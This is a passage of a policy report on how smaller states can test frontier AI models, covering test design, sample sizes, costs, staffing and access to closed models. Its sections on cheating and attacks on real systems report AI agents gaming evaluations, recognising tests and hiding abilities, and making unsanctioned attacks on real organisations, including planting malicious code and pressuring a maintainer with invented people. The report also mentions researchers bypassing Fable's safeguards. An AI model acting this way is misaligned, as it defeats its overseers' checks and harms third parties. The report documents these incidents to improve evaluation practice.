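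Israel's Office of the Chief Scientist also dates from 1968, when all of Israeli industry employed only 886 research workers with degrees. It had no full-time head until 1974. It began by sharing the cost of developing new products, and in the 1990s it helped create the country's venture capital industry.

Breznitz and Ornston think obscurity helped the agencies. Politicians had little reason to interfere, and unfamiliar partners brought new ideas. The agencies also couldn't stop larger bodies from taking over their successes, so they had to keep inventing.

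The finding comes from two countries, Finland and Israel, that were chosen because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the small, neglected agencies that achieved nothing. Sitra also needed bigger agencies to expand what it had started. Success then made both bodies attractive to politicians. Finland moved Sitra from the central bank's supervision to parliament's, and Israel made the Office pay for the country's share of European research programmes, which took a quarter of its budget by 2013. In *The Politics of Partial Success* (2018), Breznitz and Ornston themselves conclude that the model is less likely to work now that innovation policy attracts so much political attention. Breznitz and colleagues also compared eight successful agencies and found no single blueprint. Singapore's main research agency, for example, was well funded and close to the centre of government.

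An AI safety institute that a prime minister launches at a summit attracts public attention from the start. A small unit in a university or statistics office might attract less, and it could try test methods that a cautious regulator would avoid. But it would need a larger body with legal powers to adopt the methods that work, as Tekes did with Sitra's grants.

### No agreed pass mark

Medicines regulators and measurement institutes can check one another's work because they broadly agree on what a good result is. A tablet has to contain the stated dose within a set tolerance, and a new drug has to show in trials that its benefits outweigh its harms. Governments have no such agreement about AI models, so two institutes could run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

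A committee could not fix this just by choosing a number, because evaluators don't know what score on their tests would correspond to a serious danger. A drug trial measures roughly what the regulator cares about, such as whether patients recover. Nobody can run a trial to see how many people build a biological weapon with a model's help, so evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. California's computing threshold avoids the problem because the amount of computing is easy to agree on, but that amount is a poor guide to what the model will do.

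A small state can rely on a British finding that a model solved a certain share of hacking tasks, but not in the same way on a British "pass", which also involves judging how much risk is tolerable and how well Britain could cope with an attack. A state with poorly defended banks might reasonably be stricter than Britain about the same model.

Pass marks are much easier to set for systems already in use, because officials can eventually see what happened. Before buying a child-protection system like the one Eticas audited, a ministry could decide how many misses and false alarms it will accept, then check the records a year later. It would have to interpret them carefully, because they show what the authorities did but not every child who was in danger. Even so, the records can show that an evaluator was wrong, so this work is the closest thing a new AI oversight team has to ITRI's watch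 chips.

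## What people, money and equipment does testing a frontier model take?

Five people with rented computing power can run a useful test of a frontier model for less than $100,000 if salaries are moderate and each task is short. Longer tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, can cost several times as much because the model may work for hours on each attempt and the team needs hundreds of attempts.

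Suppose a central bank must decide whether to give commercial banks 30 days or only seven to fix known security flaws. It wants to know how often criminals could use a newly released open-weight model to exploit such a flaw.

### Choosing the question and the tasks

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), sets out the usual steps for evaluators who work independently of AI developers. It advises them to start with the reason for the test and then define exactly what they want to measure. "Hacking ability" would be too vague for the central bank. Its team could measure how often the model, starting from a known flaw, gets into a copy of a bank's customer database without human help.

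The bank should also decide beforehand which results would change its policy. For example, it might choose the seven-day deadline if the model succeeds in more than 20 per cent of attempts. INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, gives similar advice to evaluators short of time, money or expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises this advice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA advises them to work out first whose decision the test will inform and what would change it. They should then start with light tests to see whether a fuller one is worthwhile, and make the limits of their work clear. NAAIMES treats what poorly funded evaluators should prioritise as an open question.

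The team then needs tasks, and AISI gives away more than 200 ready-made evaluations along with its testing software, Inspect. Before using one, the team should read a sample of the tasks, because a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) may not measure what its name suggests. A benchmark is also of little use if the best models already get nearly everything right, or if the answers were in the model's training data.

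The ready-made tasks are unlikely to include the software that local banks run, so the team may have to build some tasks itself. NAAIMES deals mainly with tests in which a model answers questions. It doesn't cover building such tasks or the special problems of testing agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps by themselves. Many of its practices still apply to agents.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adds that people mostly encounter AI through products built on models, so evaluators should test the products too. For instance, a hospital buying a chatbot needs to know how the chatbot behaves with the hospital's own instructions and documents.

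Building test tasks need not be expensive. *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs* describes a small team's work on a mathematics benchmark written in Spanish. The team concludes that groups like theirs can produce useful tests if the problems reflect their own context and they publish their settings. They are judging their own work, but few foreign institutes are likely to write tasks about Peruvian banking software, for example, so even a small set would add to the tests available.

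### What a light test can miss

Tests in which a model only answers questions can be shortened much more than tests of AI agents. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that researchers cut one well-known test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent. For agent tests, choosing tasks of medium difficulty reduces the work by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

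Agents also need a large enough token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI found the same problem with its narrower hacking tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete four times out of five. For the best models, the estimate was about two hours when AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it allowed 50 million.

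INESIA's advice therefore needs a qualification. A trial with a small token budget can show the central bank that a model is able to break into several simulated banks, but if the model breaks into none, the team can't tell whether it lacks the ability or ran out of tokens. The team should give at least a few attempts a much larger budget before reassuring anyone.

### Elicitation, running and scoring

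During elicitation, a team can end up with a prompt that suits only the tasks it practised on. To avoid this, NAAIMES recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. With 100 tasks, the team might use four for early exploration, 72 for tuning its methods and 24 for the final result. It should not look at the last 24 until it has finished tuning. These proportions are a starting point, and a team with thousands of tasks can tune on a much smaller share.

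The choice of provider can also affect test results, because companies that host the same open-weight model may run it with different settings or compress it to save memory, which can make it less capable. A team that used the cheapest host might underestimate what criminals could do with a better one. A team that runs the model itself avoids this problem but needs specialised chips. Renting eight Nvidia H100s costs about $14,400 a month at the Hugging Face article's assumed rate of $2.50 per chip per hour. The largest open-weight models may need more than eight.

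NAAIMES advises starting with small runs to catch mistakes before spending much money. The team should keep complete logs of what the model received and did, along with the model version, provider and settings. Without these, nobody else can check the result or repeat the test when the developer releases a new version.

A break-in can be simple to score if the team hides a code in the simulated database and a program checks whether the model found it. Written answers are harder to score. Evaluators often use another model as a judge, and people should then mark a sample of the answers to check whether the judge agrees with them. Automatic scoring can also go badly wrong. In one airline customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Running a do-nothing agent before the real one is a cheap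 way to find such errors.

The team should report its result with the statistical uncertainty and enough detail about its methods for others to judge them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute, calls good reporting a prerequisite for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. The institute favours as much openness as possible but would keep some details secret, such as test questions about weapons. The central bank could publish its success rate and token budget without publishing the attacks that worked.

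### Cheating, test awareness and attacks on real systems

A model can get a high score without doing the task. It may search for the answers online, switch off a check that its program keeps failing, or find a solution the testers left in the environment by mistake. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In the central bank's test, the model might find the hidden code in a stray file without exploiting the flaw, and the scoring program would count this as a break-in.

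Somebody has to read the test logs, partly to learn why the model failed some tasks. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether better engineering would get the model to solve more tasks. A team with hundreds of long logs can use another model to flag suspicious passages, as long as people check a sample of its work.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software). Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent named the organisation, identified one of the operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the organisation's research. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any sign in the logs that a model suspects a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing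 about it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure this. Low scores are therefore less reliable than high ones, because a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake a break-in.

The most alarming problem is that agents have attacked real systems during tests. In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on simulated networks. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to test their full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

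In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. A faulty prompt was partly to blame, because in some runs it led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

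OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed similar incidents in their own tests that month, as Schwab and colleagues note. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to monitor tests live, require a specific reason for internet access and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

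A team of five can't watch its tests day and night, and a small institute could quickly lose its funding and partners if its agent attacked a foreign company. The team would do better to download the tools the agent needs and then cut the internet connection completely. A real attacker would be online, so the result may understate the danger, and the team should say so in its report.

### How many attempts are enough?

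The central bank wants to know the model's true success rate, but the team sees only a limited number of attempts. To estimate a success rate p to within a margin E, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

independent attempts. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. Before the test nobody knows p, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which requires the most attempts. A margin of 5 percentage points then gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 attempts. A margin of 10 points needs only 97.

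The bank needs more precision when the result is close to its threshold of 20 per cent. If the model succeeds in 31 per cent of 97 attempts, the true rate is probably between 22 and 40 per cent, which is enough to choose the shorter deadline. If it succeeds in 22 per cent, even 385 attempts are too few to show which side of the threshold the true rate is on, because the range is about 18 to 26 per cent. The team could start with about 100 attempts and continue only if the answer is still unclear. It should decide in advance when to stop, because a team that keeps checking and stops when it likes the result will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

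AISI has released a free tool that automates this kind of decision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that, in trials on public benchmarks for mathematics, science and writing, the tool saved 57 to 97 per cent of planned runs without distorting the scores. The savings depend on how many runs were planned, so a team that had planned fewer to begin with would save less.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the team runs 77 tasks five times each, it has 385 attempts, but an easy task will probably succeed every time and a hard one will probably fail every time. The repeats therefore add less information than new tasks would. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by

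1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of attempts per task and r is how similar their results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If r is 0.5, the 385 attempts are worth only 128 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to nearly 9. In AISI's July tests, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so those runs were not fully independent either.

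Rare successes are a bigger problem for safety. If the model fails in all 385 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.8 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who tried a thousand times might succeed about eight times. Before the bank takes reassurance from a score of zero, it would need to consider how many attempts criminals could make.

### What the runs and the staff cost

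*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives prices from April 2026 for a wide range of agent tests. One group of researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, is at the expensive end. One attempt at each of its 20 papers costs about $9,500, or $475 a paper, including grading.

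The table gives the cost of 385 final runs at each of these rates. It assumes another 385 runs for tuning and a team of five working on the test for three months. The illustrative salaries, including taxes and pensions, are $60,000 a year for a middle-income state and $200,000 for a rich one.

| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| One run | $1.84 | $475 |
| 385 tuning runs | $700 | $183,000 |
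| 385 final runs | $700 | $183,000 |
| Salaries, middle-income state | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| **Total, middle-income state** | **$76,000** | **$441,000** |
| Salaries, rich state | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| **Total, rich state** | **$251,000** | **$616,000** |

Almost all the spending on short tasks goes on staff, but for long tasks the runs cost more than the staff, even in a rich state. This matters particularly to middle-income states, which can hire engineers for less than rich states can but pay American prices for American models.

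The price of a run varies widely with the model and how the team uses it. The $1.84 average includes cheap models. On a set of 50 programming tasks, the most expensive combination of model and software cost about $32 a task, which would put 385 runs at about $12,000. PaperBench's figure is for o1, an old OpenAI model.

Token prices provide another check. The Hugging Face article lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents. A run in which the model reads 50 million tokens would cost $750 with Claude and $5 with Gemini, ignoring the tokens it writes and any discounts. At those prices, 385 runs would cost about $289,000 with Claude and $1,900 with Gemini. Neither model is still at the frontier, but the gap shows that a team that budgets before choosing a model could be wrong by a factor of 100.

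The length of the task matters just as much. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. At one dollar per million tokens, a billion-token run costs $1,000, and 385 such runs cost $385,000. Few small institutes could afford this for every new model, so they should save such tests for questions that cheaper methods can't settle and nobody abroad has answered.

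Spending more on a test doesn't guarantee a better measurement. On one web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software scored 40 per cent in a test that cost $1,577, while another scored 42 per cent for $171. A small team can save a lot of money by trying several combinations on a few tasks before choosing one for the full test.

### Britain's institute and smaller ones

By the end of March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. AISI also lists more than £15 million in research grants among its resources. In October 2026 the government announced a package of AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The package includes an extra £120 million ($161 million) for AISI, according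 to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Britain also has computing power that most small states would have to rent. DSIT reports that the supercomputer Isambard-AI opened at the University of Bristol in 2025. AISI allows more than 100 million tokens per task in some of its hacking tests.

The newer institutes have an average budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The extra money for AISI alone is 16 times that budget, although the government may spread it over several years. An institute with 36 staff at $200,000 each would spend $7.2 million on salaries. Spending the remaining $2.8 million entirely on evaluations would pay for about seven long ones like the one in the table. Each would measure one model on one kind of task, so the institute could not check every frontier model for every serious risk.

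A middle-income state could start with much less. Five people paid $60,000 each would cost $300,000 a year. Renting eight H100 chips for three months would add about $43,000, and short tests of commercial models might add another $20,000. The total of about $363,000, which excludes offices and security, is less than 4 per cent of the average institute's budget. With this, the state could test small and medium-sized open-weight models in its own languages, check products that ministries want to buy and repeat some foreign evaluations for practice.

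Free software makes such a small team more realistic. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. In June 2026 AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, which explains how to build the rest of a testing platform, including how to run untrusted code safely, control the cost of calls to model providers, and host very large open-weight models.

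The software is free, but someone has to install it, keep it secure and notice when it fails. At least two of the five staff should be engineers, and one of those should know computer security well. The others could be a statistician, a machine learning specialist and someone who understands the systems being tested, which for the central bank means banking software.

### Finding and keeping people

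AISI grew quickly once it had money and political support. AISI says that in the four months to February 2024, it took on 23 researchers and recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 less than two years later. It also opened an office in San Francisco, close to many of the people it wanted to hire.

Other governments will find this hard to copy. AISI could offer candidates a large research budget, pre-release access to frontier models, and work near the centre of a government that was paying close attention. A small institute has less to offer. In 2020 about 70 per cent of new doctoral graduates in AI went into industry, compared with 21 per cent in 2004, according to research cited in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Many of the people who could run an evaluation therefore already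 work in companies or expect to.

The competition for staff is also international. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. It adds that large technology companies in rich countries offer pay and resources that organisations in poorer countries cannot match. If 42 per cent of an institute's trainees left, it would have to train about nine to keep five. The estimate covers only top-tier researchers, from rich and poor countries alike, so it may understate how many of a middle-income state's best graduates leave and overstate how many of its ordinary engineers do.

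This is a reason to hire skilled engineers and statisticians who have no reputation in AI research. Okolo and Raji list Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, Johannesburg, São Paulo, Bangkok, Jakarta and Lagos among emerging AI centres. A security engineer at a Nigerian bank may learn to run evaluations faster than a prominent AI researcher would learn how Nigerian banks work. A state could also match that engineer's salary more easily, because it would compete mainly with local employers or foreign ones that hire remotely. KIST, the Korean institute that paid returning scientists three times a professor's salary, also compared its pay with local salaries.

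People with relevant experience will be scarce whatever the salary. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey of self-described algorithm auditors in which only 37 per cent had ever taken part in an audit. Employers should therefore give candidates a small open-weight model and a day to test it, and rely less on job titles.

Staff can gain experience through secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange experts and to test models together. A team of five that lends one person abroad for a year loses a fifth of its staff, while one absence would make little difference to AISI. A small state might do better to invite a foreign evaluator to work with the whole team for several months, as Singapore did with German instructors in its technical institutes. Fellowships abroad make more sense for people who have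 a job waiting at home, because others may not return after the state has paid for their fellowship.

An institute can involve many more people through research grants than it could hire. By February 2026, AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had selected 60 projects and raised £27 million with its partners. If all the money went to those projects, they would receive an average of about £450,000 each. AISI has also made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for work on AI risks to society as a whole. Its £5 million Challenge Fund has the same limit per grant, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

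These numbers measure how much research the grants have paid for, but they are weak evidence that grants build lasting capacity. A better measure would be how many of the researchers still work on AI safety in the country three years later. Grants suit a country that already has strong university groups. A state with only two would probably do better to spend the money on permanent posts in one of them.

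Evaluators also need other jobs to move to. A British government study in 2024 counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance services, such as testing and auditing, which together employed more than 12,500 people. An evaluator who leaves AISI can join one of these firms, which keeps their skills in the country. In a state with no such market, an evaluator who leaves is more likely to emigrate or return to ordinary software work.

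Steady paid work would help keep evaluators in the country, which fits Galdon Clavell and Magaard's view that skills develop where someone pays for them. If the central bank commissions a test every year and the health ministry requires one before it buys a diagnostic system, evaluators can expect to make a living there.

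## How can a state get access to models built abroad?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a closed one runs only on computers that the developer controls. What a foreign testing team can learn about a closed model therefore depends on how much access the developer, and sometimes the developer's government, allows.

### Levels of access

The public can buy access to most closed models through a chat window or an API, a connection that lets a program send requests to the model. This access is enough to test how a product responds to ordinary users, for instance whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Swahili. It is a poor way to test what the underlying model can do, because the developer puts filters between the model and the user.

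Two models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted organisations that defend computer systems. When a filter blocks a request to Fable, an older model, Opus 4.8, receives the request instead. Users get a notice, but a team that overlooked the notices would be scoring Opus 4.8 on the tasks it cared about most. Anthropic also deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a precaution, so a low hacking score for Fable is weak evidence of the model's underlying ability. A team needs something like Mythos to measure that ability, and something like Fable to measure how well the safeguards hold.

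Pre-release access gives a team more time. If the team finds a flaw before launch, the developer may fix it, and banks get a few weeks' warning of attacks that are about to become easier. But early access can still be limited, since a developer can hand over the finished product a month early with every filter switched on.

A team that holds the weights (the model's trained parameters) can do much more. It can train the model further until the model stops refusing requests, examine its internal calculations as it answers, and repeat a test years later on an identical copy. Developers of closed models guard their weights closely because anyone with a copy could run the product without paying.

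| Access | What a team can learn | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the product behaves for ordinary users, including in local languages | What the model could do without its filters |
| Version with fewer safeguards | What the model is able to do | How well the public version's filters hold |
| Either version before release | The same things, early enough to act on them | Whether the developer changes the product later |
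| Weights | How the model works inside and what further training brings out | How well the developer's own filters and monitoring work |

Testing through a developer's service also gives the developer information. Anthropic requires that Fable customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it can study attacks on its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, but a central bank that used Fable to look for weaknesses in a copy of its payment system would leave a record of them with a foreign company.

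### Agreements with developers

In April 2026 the most sought-after model was an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered it too good at finding unknown software flaws to release to the public. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also got access and published an evaluation of Mythos's performance in simulated cyberattacks that month. By early June the EU had been offered access too.

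Korea had to wait longer than Britain for access. The Asia Business Daily's *Science Committee Calls for Strategic Response to 'Mythos Shock'* reports that, at a parliamentary hearing on 28 April, the lawmaker Lee Haemin complained that Britain had got Mythos through its institute while Korea, which wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, was not in Glasswing. A vice minister replied that the government was looking into joining. In early June, Anthropic admitted a few Korean organisations. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) names the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics.

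Korea's exclusion therefore lasted about two months, but the access it gained was different from Britain's. Glasswing members use the model to find and repair flaws in important systems. That makes a telephone network safer, but it doesn't give the country an independent assessment of the model. None of the three organisations Nam names is an AI evaluation body.

The Korean government also signed memoranda with developers. The one with OpenAI, signed on 17 June, made Korea the fourth country with such an agreement, after the United States, Britain and Japan. According to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026), Korea's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI will help prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security, and will exchange technical information to develop tests that reflect Korean language and society. Officials are to settle the details at a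 later meeting.

The memorandum with Anthropic followed a day later and is more specific. According to *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결* (김, 2026), the two sides will test models for safety and misuse in Korean, red-team autonomous agents, look for weaknesses in areas such as finance, and quickly share information about threats. Google DeepMind was already a partner, and 김 cites its research ability.

The announcements of the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda don't mention pre-release access, versions with fewer safeguards, a right to publish results, or what happens if access stops. The memoranda themselves or later arrangements may cover some of this. But Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that the science ministry confirmed none of the institute's 42 model evaluations had taken place before release as of August.

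The memoranda may still be worth having. Developers know little about how their models fail in Korean, so each side has something the other wants, and an institute that already works with a developer's engineers is better placed to ask for more access. A government negotiating its first memorandum should ask for at least one named test with a date, because a developer can keep a general promise to cooperate while doing little.

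### The American order of June 2026

Korea's access to Mythos lasted less than two weeks. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

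By Anthropic's account, the order made no exception for allies. Its effects were also broader than the American government can have wanted. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the organisations that lost access to Mythos included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's own signals intelligence service.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic responded that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. In other accounts, anonymous sources said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

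A foreign government had little chance to judge who was right. Fable had been public for only three days before the order. A team that first saw the model at launch could have run some quick tests, but hardly the hundreds of attempts needed for a precise result. Britain's institute was better placed because it was one of the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

American organisations got their access back first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The government ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still "coordinating" with the government on wider access to Mythos, including for foreign partners.

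In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of its commitments to the American government is longer, and is worth comparing with what Korea had obtained from the company twelve days earlier.

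| | Promised to the American government | Announced in the Korean memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards | Early access for independent testing | Joint work on safety evaluation, including of agents |
| Threat information | Reports before publication, and notice of serious misuse | Rapid sharing |
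| Staff and computing power | Dedicated teams and a computing allowance | Not mentioned |
| Language | Not mentioned | Tests in Korean |

Anthropic already had nearly two years of testing work with American agencies, so the order doesn't explain the whole difference. But a government that can switch off a company's best product is in a much stronger position than one that can only offer it a partnership. Anthropic also signed the Korean memorandum while the order was in force, so it was promising Korea cooperation on safety when it couldn't legally give Korean organisations access to its two newest models.

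American officials can also influence access without an order. On 26 June, after conversations with the government, OpenAI said it would at first limit three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. Nextgov reports that OpenAI did not want such reviews to become permanent.

### The 30-day review

Korean newspapers were discussing a 30-day government test of new models in August. The proposal was American, and it came from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

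1. The director of the NSA decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests.
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together.

The order explicitly does not create a compulsory licence, so Money Today overstates the legal position when it writes that big American companies "must undergo" government tests. After the events of June, though, a company may not feel entirely free to refuse.

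Officials met the companies on 4 August to go through the finished framework. Fortune (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and that the government wants them in nearly finished form. Officials were considering whether to include open-weight models too, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The framework also requires high-security storage and detailed logs of everyone who uses a model, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). If developers came to expect the same from every government tester, a five-person team would have to spend much of its budget on a secure room before it could run any tests.

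The third step matters most to other states, because it gives the American government a say in who sees a model early. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The framework was complete by its August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Medicines regulators can rely on one another partly because they can read each other's assessments. A regulator in Singapore or Brazil can't rely on the American test in the same way, because its questions and pass mark are secret.

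A second American agreement could eventually be more useful abroad. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the auditors publish their findings, any government can read them. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the agreement is under 400 words long, so its effect will depend largely on how the companies interpret it.

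### Legal duties

A state can also require access by law if it has a market that developers don't want to lose. The EU has gone furthest with its AI Act of 2024, which puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

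The AI Office, which supervises these developers for the European Commission, can demand their documents. If the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

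This is much more than any memorandum offers, but it does not give the AI Office a right to test every model before release. The developer does the routine testing, and the Office's power to test models itself is mainly a way to check that work. To use this power, the Office also needs staff who know what to ask for. An official given only API access to Fable would face the same filters as any other customer.

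Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, is milder. Companies behind the very largest AI systems must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report these measures to the science ministry. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea whom the ministry can contact. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The Act gives the state no way to get a model early and inspect it. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally requires a developer to evaluate its model.

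States outside the EU may benefit from the European rules without passing any of their own. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of how much. On the sceptical view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the full European documentation only for European customers, because paperwork is cheap compared with training a model. The optimistic view rests on the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. On this view, the code's safety measures reach other countries too, because they apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

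Both are probably right about different things. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with a pathogen has little reason to undo this for Kenya. Filters are separate software, so they are easier to vary by country, and documents are easier still. A government outside the EU should therefore expect to inherit some of the safety but little of the information. Testing the model in the country's own languages remains the simplest way to find out what it has inherited.

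A small country that copied the AI Act would have much less leverage over developers than the EU has, because a developer can stay out of a market where complying would cost more than it earns. Most states would do better to legally require copies of the documents that developers have already written for the EU, since handing them over takes almost no extra work.

### Conditions in public contracts

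A government can set conditions on the AI it buys without passing a new law. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidelines in 2025 on how ministries should buy and use generative AI, with checklists for tenders and contracts. This approach suits a state that wants some control over suppliers without regulating the whole market.

The events of June suggest several things worth putting in a contract:

- a test account with full logs, so that the ministry or its university partner can check the product before and after purchase
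- notice before the supplier changes the model or its filters
- permission to share test results with other public bodies
- a replacement that the ministry has already tested, in case access stops

The second condition would have affected even customers who didn't follow the politics. When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests in ordinary programming. A ministry that chose Fable in early June to maintain its tax software would have been using a somewhat different product under the same name in July.

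Many ministries will buy AI products through an intermediary and never sign a contract with the model's developer. Anthropic, for example, has announced a partnership in which India's Tata Consultancy Services will build products on Claude for public bodies, banks and hospitals. A government that buys such a product can get notice and testing rights only if the intermediary has secured them from Anthropic. A large intermediary may be able to negotiate these rights more easily than a small country's health ministry could, so buyers have some reason to prefer an intermediary that already has them.

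Purchasing conditions cover only what the state buys, usually after release. They don't affect the model a criminal rents or the chatbot a teenager uses at home. No contract could have kept Fable running on 13 June either, so the tested replacement belongs on the list.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models offer the deepest access, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a state has already downloaded. The best of them, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models.

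For many purposes, the delay matters less than it seems. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. This doesn't show that Kimi matches Mythos, because Anthropic was defending its product and the flaws were minor ones that even Anthropic's own small models could exploit. But Nextgov reports that Chinese open models are beginning to show hacking abilities similar to those of the main American models.

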